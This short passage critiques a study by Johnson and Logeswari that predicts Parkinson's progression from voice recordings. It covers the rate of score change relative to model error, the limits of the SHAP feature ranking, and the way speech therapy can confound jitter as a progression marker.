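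Johnson and Logeswari did use repeated recordings, with a median follow-up of 11.4 months. Their model's predicted scores rose by about 0.28 points a month in moderate Parkinson's. At that rate, a patient's score would take about ten months to change by as much as the model's average error of 2.74 points, though smaller changes could be detectable if the errors for one person stay similar from month to month. Their SHAP ranking combines differences between patients with changes within patients, so it doesn't show which features track progression.

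Speech therapy can steady a patient's voice while the disease progresses, so a clinic that relied on jitter to track the disease would record an improvement. To check whether jitter tracks the disease, researchers would have to compare it with an independent measure, such as a neurologist's examination, in patients with and without speech therapy.
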